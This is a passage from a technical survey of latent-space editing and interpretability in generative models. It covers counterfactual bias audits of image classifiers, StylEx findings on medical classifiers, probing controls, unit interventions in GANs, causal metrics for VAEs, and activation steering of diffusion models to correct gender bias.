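bias = P(y_r = 0, y_c = 1) − P(y_r = 1, y_c = 0)

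It is positive if the edit turns "not attractive" into "attractive" more often than the reverse. Two ordinary image changes served as controls:

| Change | Labels that flipped | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | −0.009 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
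| Blond hair | 11.5% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 0.073 |

With every hair colour, adding pale skin made the classifier more likely to output "attractive". As a control, brightening the whole image flipped about as many labels, but equally often to "attractive" and away from it. This makes it less likely that the classifier was only responding to lighter pixels.

A classifier can have zero bias and still change its decisions about many individuals, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The brightening control has a bias of almost zero, yet it changed the decision for nearly one face in five. Zero bias is therefore not enough to show counterfactual fairness, although Dash and colleagues argue that it is. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains that this standard, which Kusner and colleagues proposed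 in 2017, requires the decision about an individual to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes.

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, avoid this cancellation by calculating two separate probabilities. Necessity is the chance that a face with the attribute and a positive result gets a negative result when the attribute is removed. Sufficiency is the chance that a face with neither gets a positive result when the attribute is added. If darkening the skin changes the label of 20 out of 100 pale faces classified as attractive, the necessity of pale skin is 0.2. But their latent edits also change other attributes that tend to accompany the chosen one. Alipour and colleagues consider this more realistic, but a score then can't be attributed to the chosen attribute alone.

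Dash and colleagues also used their counterfactuals to retrain the classifier, with a penalty for treating an image and its counterfactual differently. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and accuracy hardly changed (82.3% against 82.6%). This is a weak test of fairness because the same generator produced the images used to retrain the classifier and to measure its bias.

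The causal graph can also be wrong or contested. Dash and colleagues chose not to edit CelebA's "male" attribute because people's perceptions of gender are too inconsistent to give a clear graph. Denton and colleagues had also left it out, arguing that such an edit would change a set of stereotyped features and present them as gender.

### Finding features that nobody has named

All these audits start with attributes that the auditor thought to test. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020), in *Plausible Counterfactuals*, start instead with the classifier's output and search for small, realistic changes that flip it, but their search covers only 13 named attributes. For a medical scan, even experts may not know which features a classifier uses.

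*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which looks for these features among the style channels of StyleGAN2. An ordinary GAN may never learn to draw the details that matter to a particular classifier, so StylEx trains the generator with the classifier. An encoder converts an image x into a code w, and the generator receives both w and the classifier's output C(x). The generator must produce an image x′ that looks real and closely resembles x. An additional loss,

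KL( C(x′) ‖ C(x) )

penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. If a tiny spot on a retina determines the diagnosis, leaving it out becomes costly.

The program then searches for the channels that most affect the classifier's output. For each channel, it raises and lowers the style value in many images and records the average change in the classifier's raw score for a class. It selects the channel with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose result that channel alone can explain, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards channels that move the score in the same direction whether their value goes up or down.

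The table shows how often changing up to ten channels flipped the classifier's decision, over 1,000 images per classifier. The ordinary generator is a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier but searched in the same way:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
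| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas. Without it, the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no edit could show what the classifier treats as disease. An audit with an unsuitable generator can therefore miss a visible feature even when the classifier relies on it heavily.

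After seeing examples of two features, people matched a new animation to the right feature in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the classifier. For the age classifier, everyone who described the top feature used the word "glasses". The correlation between glasses and age also caused entanglement in InterFaceGAN, but here the classifier appears to use it.

The study doesn't prove that the visible change causes the change in score. A channel that adds glasses could also alter the image in a way that people don't notice but that affects the classifier's score. StylEx's training might encourage this, since it rewards the generator for reproducing the classifier's output by any means. Pasting real glasses onto photographs would be a useful independent check.

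### Eyes and chest X-rays

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers for photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers looked at each classifier's strongest features. The clinicians described the visible change, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the prediction.

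| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Fits known biology |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably reflects sex and age |
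| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly the type of X-ray machine |
| Black patient | Less volume in the upper lungs | Probably a confounder |
| Black patient | Lower collarbones | Probably a confounder |

StylEx found the known signs without being given them, which is a useful check on the method. The eyeliner result points to a problem with the classifier, which may link eyeliner to low haemoglobin because women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin and are more likely to wear eyeliner. The same edit raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, which supports this explanation. Lang and colleagues conclude that developers would have to address this problem before considering such a classifier for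 use.

Confounders can also come from how a hospital takes its images. Outpatients usually stand for a chest X-ray, while sicker patients may be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which makes the collarbones appear higher. The panel had expected more bedside images among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, but StylEx showed that the classifier associated Black patients with lower collarbones. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) checked the dataset and report that Black patients made up a smaller share of the bedside images than of the standing ones, which is consistent with the classifier. The feature may therefore reflect which patients were X-rayed in bed at one hospital.

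Thickening a pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted blood sugar. This was also surprising, because the ring becomes more common with age and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel hypothesised that the screening programme that supplied the photographs sends its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are unusually healthy.

These interpretations are hypotheses. The edits show that a change in the image changes the classifier's output, but they don't show why the feature is associated with the disease, and Lang and colleagues make no causal claim about that. In some cases the experts couldn't describe or explain the change. Several of the classifiers were also fairly weak. The one for high blood sugar ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it only 70% of the time, so its features are a poor guide to the condition.

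### Audits since 2025

Researchers have since moved from GANs towards diffusion models, as *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* (2025) describes. The new images can be so realistic that eye specialists in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025) could hardly distinguish edited retinal images from real ones. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses flow matching to explain image classifiers, though its tests cover only small pictures of digits and common objects. Explicit causal graphs remain in use. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026) combines one with a VAE and follows the same three steps as ImageCFGen, but to teach diagnosis rather than to audit a classifier.

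Greater realism doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Denton and colleagues described, since a convincing edit can still change two things at once. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that a generated counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about what images look like, or a side effect of the search. It therefore proposes an audit without a generator, which uses the classifier's own explanations, identifying the evidence behind a decision, to build a nearby image that the classifier assigns to another class. This shows the boundary more directly, but the new image isn't guaranteed to look realistic. An auditor may learn how to change the classifier's answer without learning which recognisable property, such as eyeliner, the classifier relies on.

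## Can directions show what the generator itself has learned?

Researchers also use latent edits to study the generator itself. For example, they might ask whether a generator of church photographs has learned that doors belong on buildings and not on trees. Such experiments can support three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A property can be read from the code | A linear classifier predicts the property for new codes | Random labels; an untrained model |
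| Changing the code changes the property | The property becomes stronger in edited images | Random directions of the same length |
| A known internal component produces the property | Removing the component removes the property, and activating it adds the property | Random components; effects on other properties |

### Reading a property from a code

The weakest claim is almost always true of a generator because the code determines everything visible in the image, apart from details that come from random layer noise. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *GAN Dissection* about the activations at any layer. These contain everything needed to draw a tree, so the question is how they encode the tree.

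A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from codes or activations. It tests only whether a single weighted sum of the numbers is enough to predict that property. Its accuracy means little without a control, because a probe can fit meaningless labels. With 512 coordinates, it can usually fit any two-class labelling of up to 513 random codes, so only its accuracy on new codes is informative.

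Even new examples can be too easy a test for a probe if they repeat parts of the training data, as sentences repeat words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore gives each word a random label and measures how well a probe memorizes these labels. In one test on parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy with the real labels and 71.2% with the random ones. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity, here 26 points.

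*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes another control, in which the same probe is trained on a model with random weights. Probes can decode a significant amount of information from such a model, so only the probe's improvement on the trained model is evidence of learning. A researcher can apply this control to a VAE by running photographs through an untrained encoder. A plain GAN has no equally simple version, because an untrained generator's images contain no smiles or doors to label.

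A probe that passes both controls still doesn't show that the model uses the property. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) extracted properties with high accuracy even when the model's task didn't require them. A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the property can't be read linearly at the layer tested (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

### Changing a property by moving the code

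In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) studied StyleGAN generators of rooms and outdoor scenes. They distinguished the properties a classifier can detect in an image from those the generator can vary. For example, a classifier can label every bedroom as an "enclosed area", but this doesn't mean the generator can vary that property.

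They first found a direction n for each property by fitting a flat boundary, much as InterFaceGAN does. Then they moved 1,000 new codes along n and scored the images again:

Δs = (1/K) Σ max( F(G(z_k + 2n)) − F(G(z_k)), 0 )

Here F is the classifier's score for the property and K is the number of codes. Among 102 scene attributes, "sunny" ranked highly for all the outdoor generators and "lighting" for all the indoor ones. "Boating" ranked highly for bridges and "eating" for kitchens.

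This measure needs a control with random directions because it replaces every decrease with zero. Suppose a useless direction changes the scores by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average change is zero, but Δs is 0.1/√(2π), or about 0.04.

A random direction in 512 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to n, so a step of length 2 along it typically changes n·z by only about 0.09, compared with 2 for a step of the same length along n. If random steps raise the classifier's score as much as steps along n, the classifier is probably responding to something else, such as a loss of image quality.

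Yang and colleagues repeated their test on separate groups of StyleGAN's 14 layers. The first two layers mainly controlled a room's layout, the next four its objects, the next six its lighting and similar attributes, and the last two its colours. This narrows down where the generator produces each property, although a group of layers is still a large part of the network.

### Associations that GANSpace exposed

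Härkönen and colleagues found directions with PCA and noticed that edits along them had unexpected side effects. Making a car more "sporty" tended to put it on an open road, while a more "family" car appeared in woods or on city streets. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. At the "male" extreme of a gender edit, the person seemed to be in front of a microphone.

Other edits failed on certain images. A wrinkle edit aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's face. Makeup and lipstick edits worked on faces that looked female but had little or no effect on those that looked male. Using an age edit and a masculinity edit together produced every combination except a masculine child.

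These results are evidence of learned associations because the generator's weights stayed fixed and nobody requested a road. However, the side effects could come from a poor choice of direction, and another direction might change only the car.

The failed edits are harder to explain this way. If each coordinate simply added its own effect to the image, the same edit would change every face equally. The wrinkle edit changed some faces more than others, so its effect must depend on the rest of the code.

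This still doesn't prove that the generator can't draw a wrinkled child. Suppose wrinkles appear when some coordinate exceeds 1, and the edit adds 2 to it. An adult who starts at 0 gets wrinkles and a child who starts at −3 doesn't, but a larger edit would give both wrinkles.

The makeup edit may also be a partial gender edit, because it adds the first principal component at a single layer, and adding that component at every layer changes apparent gender in the StyleGAN2 face model. StyleGAN2 might still draw makeup on men in response to a different edit, such as a change to the lipstick channel that Wu and colleagues found.

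The source of the associations is also uncertain. Härkönen and colleagues consider it plausible that the roads reflect typical marketing photographs of cars, but confirming this would require counting the backgrounds in the training photographs. They also illustrate these effects with examples rather than success rates, so it isn't clear how consistent the associations are.

### Matching units to objects

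To find out which parts of a generator produce an object, Bau and colleagues examined individual units. A unit is one channel of a layer's activations, a small map with a value for each position in the image. They mainly studied PGGANs trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and bedrooms.

A separate segmentation network marked the pixels that showed each kind of object in the generated images. Bau and colleagues enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image and marked the positions where its value exceeded a threshold. They then compared the two marked regions using intersection over union:

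IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

For example, if a unit is active over 100 pixels, a tree covers 120 and the overlap is 55, the IoU is 55/165, or 0.33. One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint.

Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and units in the late layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The number of matching units grew during training. This comparison across training is the closest equivalent here to an untrained-model control, but it is imperfect because a PGGAN also produces low-resolution images early in training.

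The accuracy of the labels depends on the segmentation network, which detected "sky" and "building" in distorted bedrooms generated by an older GAN. The network did better on a living room generator, where raters judged its labels accurate for 149 of the 154 units that both people and the network could label.

A good match between a unit's activity and an object in the image is still only a correlation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit in a kitchen generator that was active on windows. A threshold on this unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image contained a large window. But the generator also produced large windows when the unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

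### Switching units off and on

To test for causation, Bau and colleagues changed units while the generator was drawing. They switched a unit off by setting it to zero, and switched it on by setting it to its average value where the object appears. The average causal effect of a set of units is

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on and x_off are the images with the units on and off, and s measures how much of the object the segmentation network finds. Objects usually depended on several units, so Bau and colleagues searched for sets of 20 units with a large δ. Switching units on or off is mathematically similar to an edit with a latent direction, except that it changes only the chosen units and positions inside the network.

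Bau and colleagues (2020) took a generator of church images and switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. This removed 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the buildings. However, the later layers might instead fill in a wall once the tree signal is gone.

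Switching on 20 door units could add a door whose size and style suited the building. This worked best where there was already a window, and almost never worked in the sky or on a tree. Bau and colleagues traced the signal through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. The response of the later layers therefore depends on the surroundings, although the experiment didn't show how they suppress a misplaced door.

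Switching off 20 units linked to windows removed most windows from conference rooms, but windows in bedrooms were much harder to remove. In some types of scene, the windows shrank or turned into similar objects such as paintings. Tables and chairs in conference rooms were also hard to remove, and shrank without disappearing. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it, as a bedroom requires a window. Another possibility is that more than 20 units can draw windows in bedrooms.

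Bau and colleagues also used random units as a control. Of the 512 units in one layer, they identified 20 linked to visible defects. Switching these off reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% when random units were switched off. The improvement therefore depended on which units were switched off.

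### Interventions inside a VAE

A VAE's encoder gives researchers more places to intervene. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, combine four kinds of test:

- **Input interventions** change one factor of an image, such as an object's position, and record how the code changes.
- **Latent interventions** change one coordinate of the code and record how the decoded image changes.
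- **Activation patching** replaces a unit's activation for one image with its activation for another.
- **Mediation analysis** measures how much of an input change's effect passes through one component. It replaces only that component's activations and divides the resulting effect by the total effect.

Input interventions are easy with computer-drawn shapes but rarely possible with photographs of faces.

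Roy and colleagues also define three metrics. Causal effect strength (CES) measures how much coordinate i changes the output:

CES_i = E[ ‖D(z) − D(z̃_i)‖² ]

Here D is the decoder and z̃_i is the code z with coordinate i set to a different value. The tests sweep each coordinate from −3 to 3.

Intervention specificity measures how concentrated the change is:

S_i = 1 / (H(p_i) + ε)

Here p_i is each pixel's share of the total squared change, H is the entropy of these shares, and ε is a small constant. A change spread evenly over 16 pixels has an entropy of log 16, or 2.8, and a specificity of 0.36, while one spread evenly over 4,096 pixels has a specificity of 0.12.

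Circuit modularity measures whether different factors affect a layer differently:

M = 1 − (average of |ρ(Δa_i, Δa_j)| over all pairs of factors)

Here Δa_i is the change in the layer's activations when factor i changes, and ρ is the correlation between two such changes. M is close to 1 when the changes are unrelated.

A high score on any of these metrics shows that a coordinate matters, but someone still has to find out what concept it controls. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that moving a large object and slightly changing the colour of the whole image can give the same CES.

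### Results for six kinds of VAE

Roy and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on five data sets, with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 models. All the codes had ten coordinates. Unlike the other five kinds, VQ-VAE replaces parts of the code with the nearest entries in a learned list. The table gives the average disentanglement and CES for three of the data sets:

| Model | dSprites: disentanglement | dSprites: CES | 3DShapes: disentanglement | 3DShapes: CES | CelebA: disentanglement | CelebA: CES |
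|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.100 | 8.2 | 0.669 | 22.8 | 0.099 | 15.9 |
| β-VAE | 0.305 | 5.0 | 0.805 | 18.8 | 0.087 | 14.9 |
| FactorVAE | 0.104 | 7.7 | 0.749 | 21.3 | 0.078 | 14.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.090 | 8.2 | 0.681 | 22.9 | 0.081 | 15.7 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.171 | 7.9 | 0.867 | 19.5 | 0.073 | 15.9 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.424 | 9.4 | 0.052 | 2.3 |

On dSprites and 3DShapes, which contain computer-drawn shapes, models with better disentanglement tended to have weaker causal effects. The correlations were −0.95 and −0.98, but they were calculated from only five and four models, respectively. Roy and colleagues explain that a strong KL penalty suppresses some coordinates and forces the rest to specialize. In a single-seed test on dSprites, raising β, the weight on this penalty, from 1 to 16 increased disentanglement from 0.09 to 0.57 and reduced CES from 8.1 to 3.1.

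The trade-off did not appear on CelebA, where every penalty made disentanglement slightly worse. Attributes of real faces are correlated, while these penalties favour independent coordinates.

β-VAE also did worse than a standard VAE on MPI3D, the robotic arm images. Roy and colleagues argue that β-VAE runs out of usable coordinates when the data has many factors, and MPI3D has seven. But β-VAE also did worse on SmallNORB, a set of greyscale object images with only five factors, as many as dSprites. The number of factors therefore can't be the whole explanation.

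VQ-VAE's low CES comes mainly from a problem with the test. When an intervention moves a code slightly, the model snaps it back to the nearest entry in its list, and the image doesn't change. VQ-VAE still had the lowest reconstruction loss, so the information in its codes clearly mattered. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping whole entries instead.

Modularity was concentrated in the latent code. On 3DShapes, DIP-VAE-II scored 0.80 there but close to zero in most other layers. On CelebA, it had a modularity of 0.68 but a disentanglement score of only 0.073, so separate patterns of activation don't guarantee separate concepts.

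### Why the method failed on tabular data

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether these findings hold for tables of data, such as income or credit records. They trained 75 VAEs of five kinds on four such data sets and on dSprites. Many of the findings did not carry over. They also proposed a correction to CES.

The original CES sweeps every coordinate from −3 to 3, whatever values it normally takes. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1, a value of 3 is 30 standard deviations from its mean, where the decoder has had no training. The corrected version instead uses the values

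z_d = μ_d + σ_d t, with t from −3 to 3

Here μ_d is the coordinate's mean, and σ_d is the larger of the spread of the encoder's means across the data and the typical noise added to a single code. The new CES is the average absolute change in the decoder's outputs. If the decoder is roughly linear, the fixed sweep gives a score 1/σ_d times as large, which is a tenfold overestimate in this example.

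Such a large error should be rare in a well-trained standard VAE or β-VAE. If a coordinate's codes are too narrow, the encoder can stretch them and the decoder can undo the stretching, which reduces the KL penalty without changing the output. At the best scale, the variance of the means and the average noise variance add to 1. The larger of the two standard deviations is then at least about 0.71, so the fixed sweep overestimates CES by a factor of at most about 1.4. The published results use the corrected CES, so they don't show how much difference the correction made.

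The failure of β-VAE on tables was much larger than this:

| Data | CES, standard VAE | CES, β-VAE | Reconstruction error, standard VAE | Reconstruction error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

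On the income data, changing any coordinate of β-VAE's code had almost no effect on the output. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the data. The columns of a table are more varied and less redundant than neighbouring pixels, so the same penalty removes more of what the decoder needs. The number of outputs may also matter, because one coordinate for position can improve thousands of pixels at once, while the wine data has only 11 features.

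CES and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886 across the 75 models, so a low CES may simply indicate a poor model. Roy and colleagues reply that the penalty weakens the coordinates by making reconstruction worse, and that adjusting for reconstruction error did not change the models' ranking. The adjustment made the differences between models smaller, however, and the researchers recommend always reporting the error alongside CES.

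Modularity, which Roy and colleagues compute with a different formula, averaged 0.092 on tables and 0.125 on dSprites. As a control, they assigned the input features to groups at random. Average modularity over all the models was 0.099 with meaningful groups and 0.080 with random ones, so most of the score doesn't depend on whether the groups are meaningful.

Mediation analysis couldn't show where the encoder processed a feature, because the encoder's structure makes the result the same at every layer. This version of the analysis changes a group of features and measures the total effect on the code, T. It then repeats the change with one layer frozen at its original activations and measures the remaining effect, R. The mediation ratio is (T − R)/T. In an encoder with a single chain of layers, every signal passes through every layer, so freezing any layer makes R zero and the ratio 1. The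 measured ratio was close to 1 for every layer and group of features, including on dSprites.

The 2025 study had reported very different values for β-VAE on dSprites. For shape, they were 0.139 and 0.120 in the first two encoder layers and 0.001 in the third, which Roy and colleagues took as evidence that the early layers do most of the processing. They later suggested that the spatial structure of convolutional encoders avoids the problem. But those encoders are also single chains of layers, so replacing a whole layer should transmit the whole effect. The low values may depend on how much of each layer the test replaced, so they are weak evidence about where the processing happens.

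## Do the same directions steer diffusion models and language models?

In a VAE or a GAN, one latent code determines the output, so an editor changes the code once and runs the generator. Diffusion models and language models have no such compact code. A diffusion model turns noise into an image over many steps, running the same network at each one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token passes through many layers. An editor therefore adds the vector to the activations inside the network:

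h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction and α is the edit strength. Adding αv to h is called activation steering. Researchers usually compute v as they did for GANs, from a difference of means or a linear classifier. They must now also choose where to add it, which can be at several layers and over a range of denoising steps in a diffusion model or tokens in a language model.

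### Latent directions in 2026

Diffusion models have become the dominant class of generative model (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*). Most people now edit a picture by typing an instruction such as "make the person happier". The tools that follow these instructions are reliable enough for research. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues used them to make 100 pairs of images for each of eight concepts, and had to redo fewer than 5% of the edits (2026, *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*).

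Latent directions still let users adjust the strength of an edit continuously, whereas it is hard to ask in words for a slightly larger smile. Researchers can also add a vector at one layer to test what that layer does, while an instruction affects the whole system at once. Much of the recent work on directions therefore aims to understand models or correct their biases, with photo editing as a secondary use.

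### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a small grid with many channels and then expands it again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited the activations at the narrowest point, which they named h-space. Simply changing these activations has little effect on the image, because of how a denoising step works. In its deterministic form, the step is

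x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} P + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε, where P = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε) / √ᾱ_t

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱ_t is a number set in advance for each step that rises towards 1 as the image becomes clean. P is the model's current estimate of the finished image, and the second term adds back the right amount of noise for the next step.

An edit to h changes ε by Δε, and this change enters the two terms with opposite signs. If ᾱ_t is 0.50 and ᾱ_{t−1} is 0.52, the first term changes by −0.72Δε and the second by +0.69Δε, so only about 4% of the first term's change remains. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the edited activations to compute P and the original ones to compute the second term. They edited only the earlier, noisier steps and let the later steps run normally.

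They trained a small network for each attribute to output the change in h. They report that the same change had much the same effect on different images, that scaling the change scaled its effect, and that the change was consistent across denoising steps. The method worked on three diffusion architectures and on pictures of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms.

Plain vector arithmetic works in h-space too. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding a difference vector to the activations makes a smile appear. However, h-space determines only part of the image, because the U-Net's skip connections carry other information past the bottleneck and the starting noise also affects the result. An edit in h-space is therefore less complete than an edit to a GAN's code.

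*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) applies the geometric approach from GANs and VAEs to diffusion models. It uses the metric JᵀJ, where J is here the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to the model's internal features, to find a set of local editing directions for each image and denoising step.

### Does one direction work at every denoising step?

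The early steps of a diffusion model determine the coarse content of an image and the late steps add fine detail, so a direction might stop working partway through. The evidence is mixed. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), which uses h-space to guide artistic style, reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters at all four noise levels it examined. But Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, found that activations taken directly from prompts depended strongly on the step and mixed several properties. They solved this by adapting the model to predict the finished image in a single step and recording the activations from that step.

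They used the results to look for bias without generating any images. If h₀, h_f and h_m are the activations for "a doctor", "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", their measure is

Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀)

where d is the cosine distance. A positive value means that the unmarked prompt is closer to the male version. Chefs, construction workers and police officers came out closer to male, while teachers were more balanced. Rewording the prompts as "man" and "woman" gave closely correlated results (0.92). When the researchers did generate images from the unmarked prompts, the professions closest to male also produced the fewest female-looking people, which supports the measure.

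Step size is another problem. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoNaviDiff* that adding a perpendicular vector to h makes h longer, as it does with a GAN's latent code. The lengths of the bottleneck and skip activations normally rise and fall together, and images show visible flaws when they don't. *GeoNaviDiff* instead moves h along an arc that keeps the length of h constant.

The direction of each arc comes from StyleGAN. The researchers invert a photograph into a StyleGAN code, change one style channel and generate images from the original and edited codes. They add the same noise to both images, pass them through the diffusion model and compare the bottleneck activations. A network learns to predict this difference and apply it to the original photograph. StyleGAN supplies a control for a single property, while the diffusion model reproduces the photograph more accurately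 than GAN inversion can. StyleGAN's channels are still useful even though newer models generate better images, because diffusion models don't provide such a set of separate controls.

Zhang and colleagues found that new images generated by a diffusion model were easy to steer, but images it had memorized from its training data were hard to steer. The memorized images produced large activations in a few neurons, while activations for new images were spread more evenly. The researchers also proved that memorization can occur in a simplified two-layer network when the weights store individual training images. Such a network has learned specific images instead of the general patterns that a direction could change.

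### Steering what the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, but the image usually shows one. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where diffusion models determine such details. They generated images from a general prompt, labelled them with a classifier, and trained a separate linear probe on the activations of each layer at each denoising step. They used the unit normal of each probe's boundary as the steering vector for that layer and step. This is essentially InterFaceGAN's method, repeated for each place where an edit is possible.

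The probes worked best after self-attention layers, where different parts of the image exchange information. They did worse after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that because the prompt contains no word for gender, the decision must start from chance patterns in the noise. Self-attention then combines these patterns into a consistent person, for example by matching a hairstyle with lipstick elsewhere in the image.

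Steering tests support this explanation. The researchers measured how far the shares of men and women were from an even split. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older but widely studied model, the distance was 0.564, or a split of about 90 to 10. Steering after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365 (about 76 to 24), and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085 (about 56 to 44).

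In the larger model SDXL, they steered 100 images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama and varied which of the 70 self-attention layers they edited:

| Layers steered | Steering succeeded | Similarity to original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The 20 best layers clearly did better than random ones, but random layers still succeeded half the time, so the decision isn't confined to those 20. The random layers' similarity score was high partly because some images didn't change. The test used a trained vector in every layer. Putting a random vector in the best layers would have shown how much of the effect depends on the direction itself.

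### Each profession needs its own edit strength

An editor can also change what the diffusion model receives from the prompt. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) worked with FLUX.1-dev, which receives the whole prompt as one CLIP vector and as a more detailed encoding from a second text network. They edited only the CLIP vector, not activations inside the image network. To get a "female" direction, they subtracted the vector for a profession from the vector for the same profession with "female" added, averaged the differences over ten professions, and scaled the result to length 1.

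They then tested the directions on two professions left out of the average. "Carpenter" produced images of men by default and switched to women near α = 0.75, while "nurse" produced women and switched to men only near α = 1.5. To check that the person still looked like a carpenter or a nurse, they used three models that answer questions about images. The models' confidence in the profession held up through the change of gender but fell sharply above α = 3.

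A stronger default takes a larger edit to overcome, so a correction that uses one strength everywhere works unevenly. With α fixed at 1.25 and an even mix of male and female vectors, mechanics came out almost perfectly balanced, but nurses reached an entropy of 0.95, which corresponds to a gender split of about 37 to 63 instead of the target 50 to 50. When the vectors also specified race, the entropy for nurses fell to 0.68, or a split of about 18 to 82. Similarly, in scGen, one direction suited several cell types, but each needed a different strength.

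The "male" and "female" directions were positively correlated rather than opposite. Each is a difference from a prompt that mentions no gender, so both include whatever changes when a prompt mentions any gender. Subtracting one direction from the other would cancel this shared part. Sambandham and Schön also warn that a single vector for the whole prompt can't treat two people in a picture differently. For example, it may make everyone in "a team of doctors" the same gender.

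### When an edit holds and then jumps

These results suggest that the average effect grows steadily with α, but individual images can still change abruptly. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found abrupt changes in FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the same family of models. As they increased the strength of a linear edit for curly hair, the hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled, with hardly any wavy hair in between.

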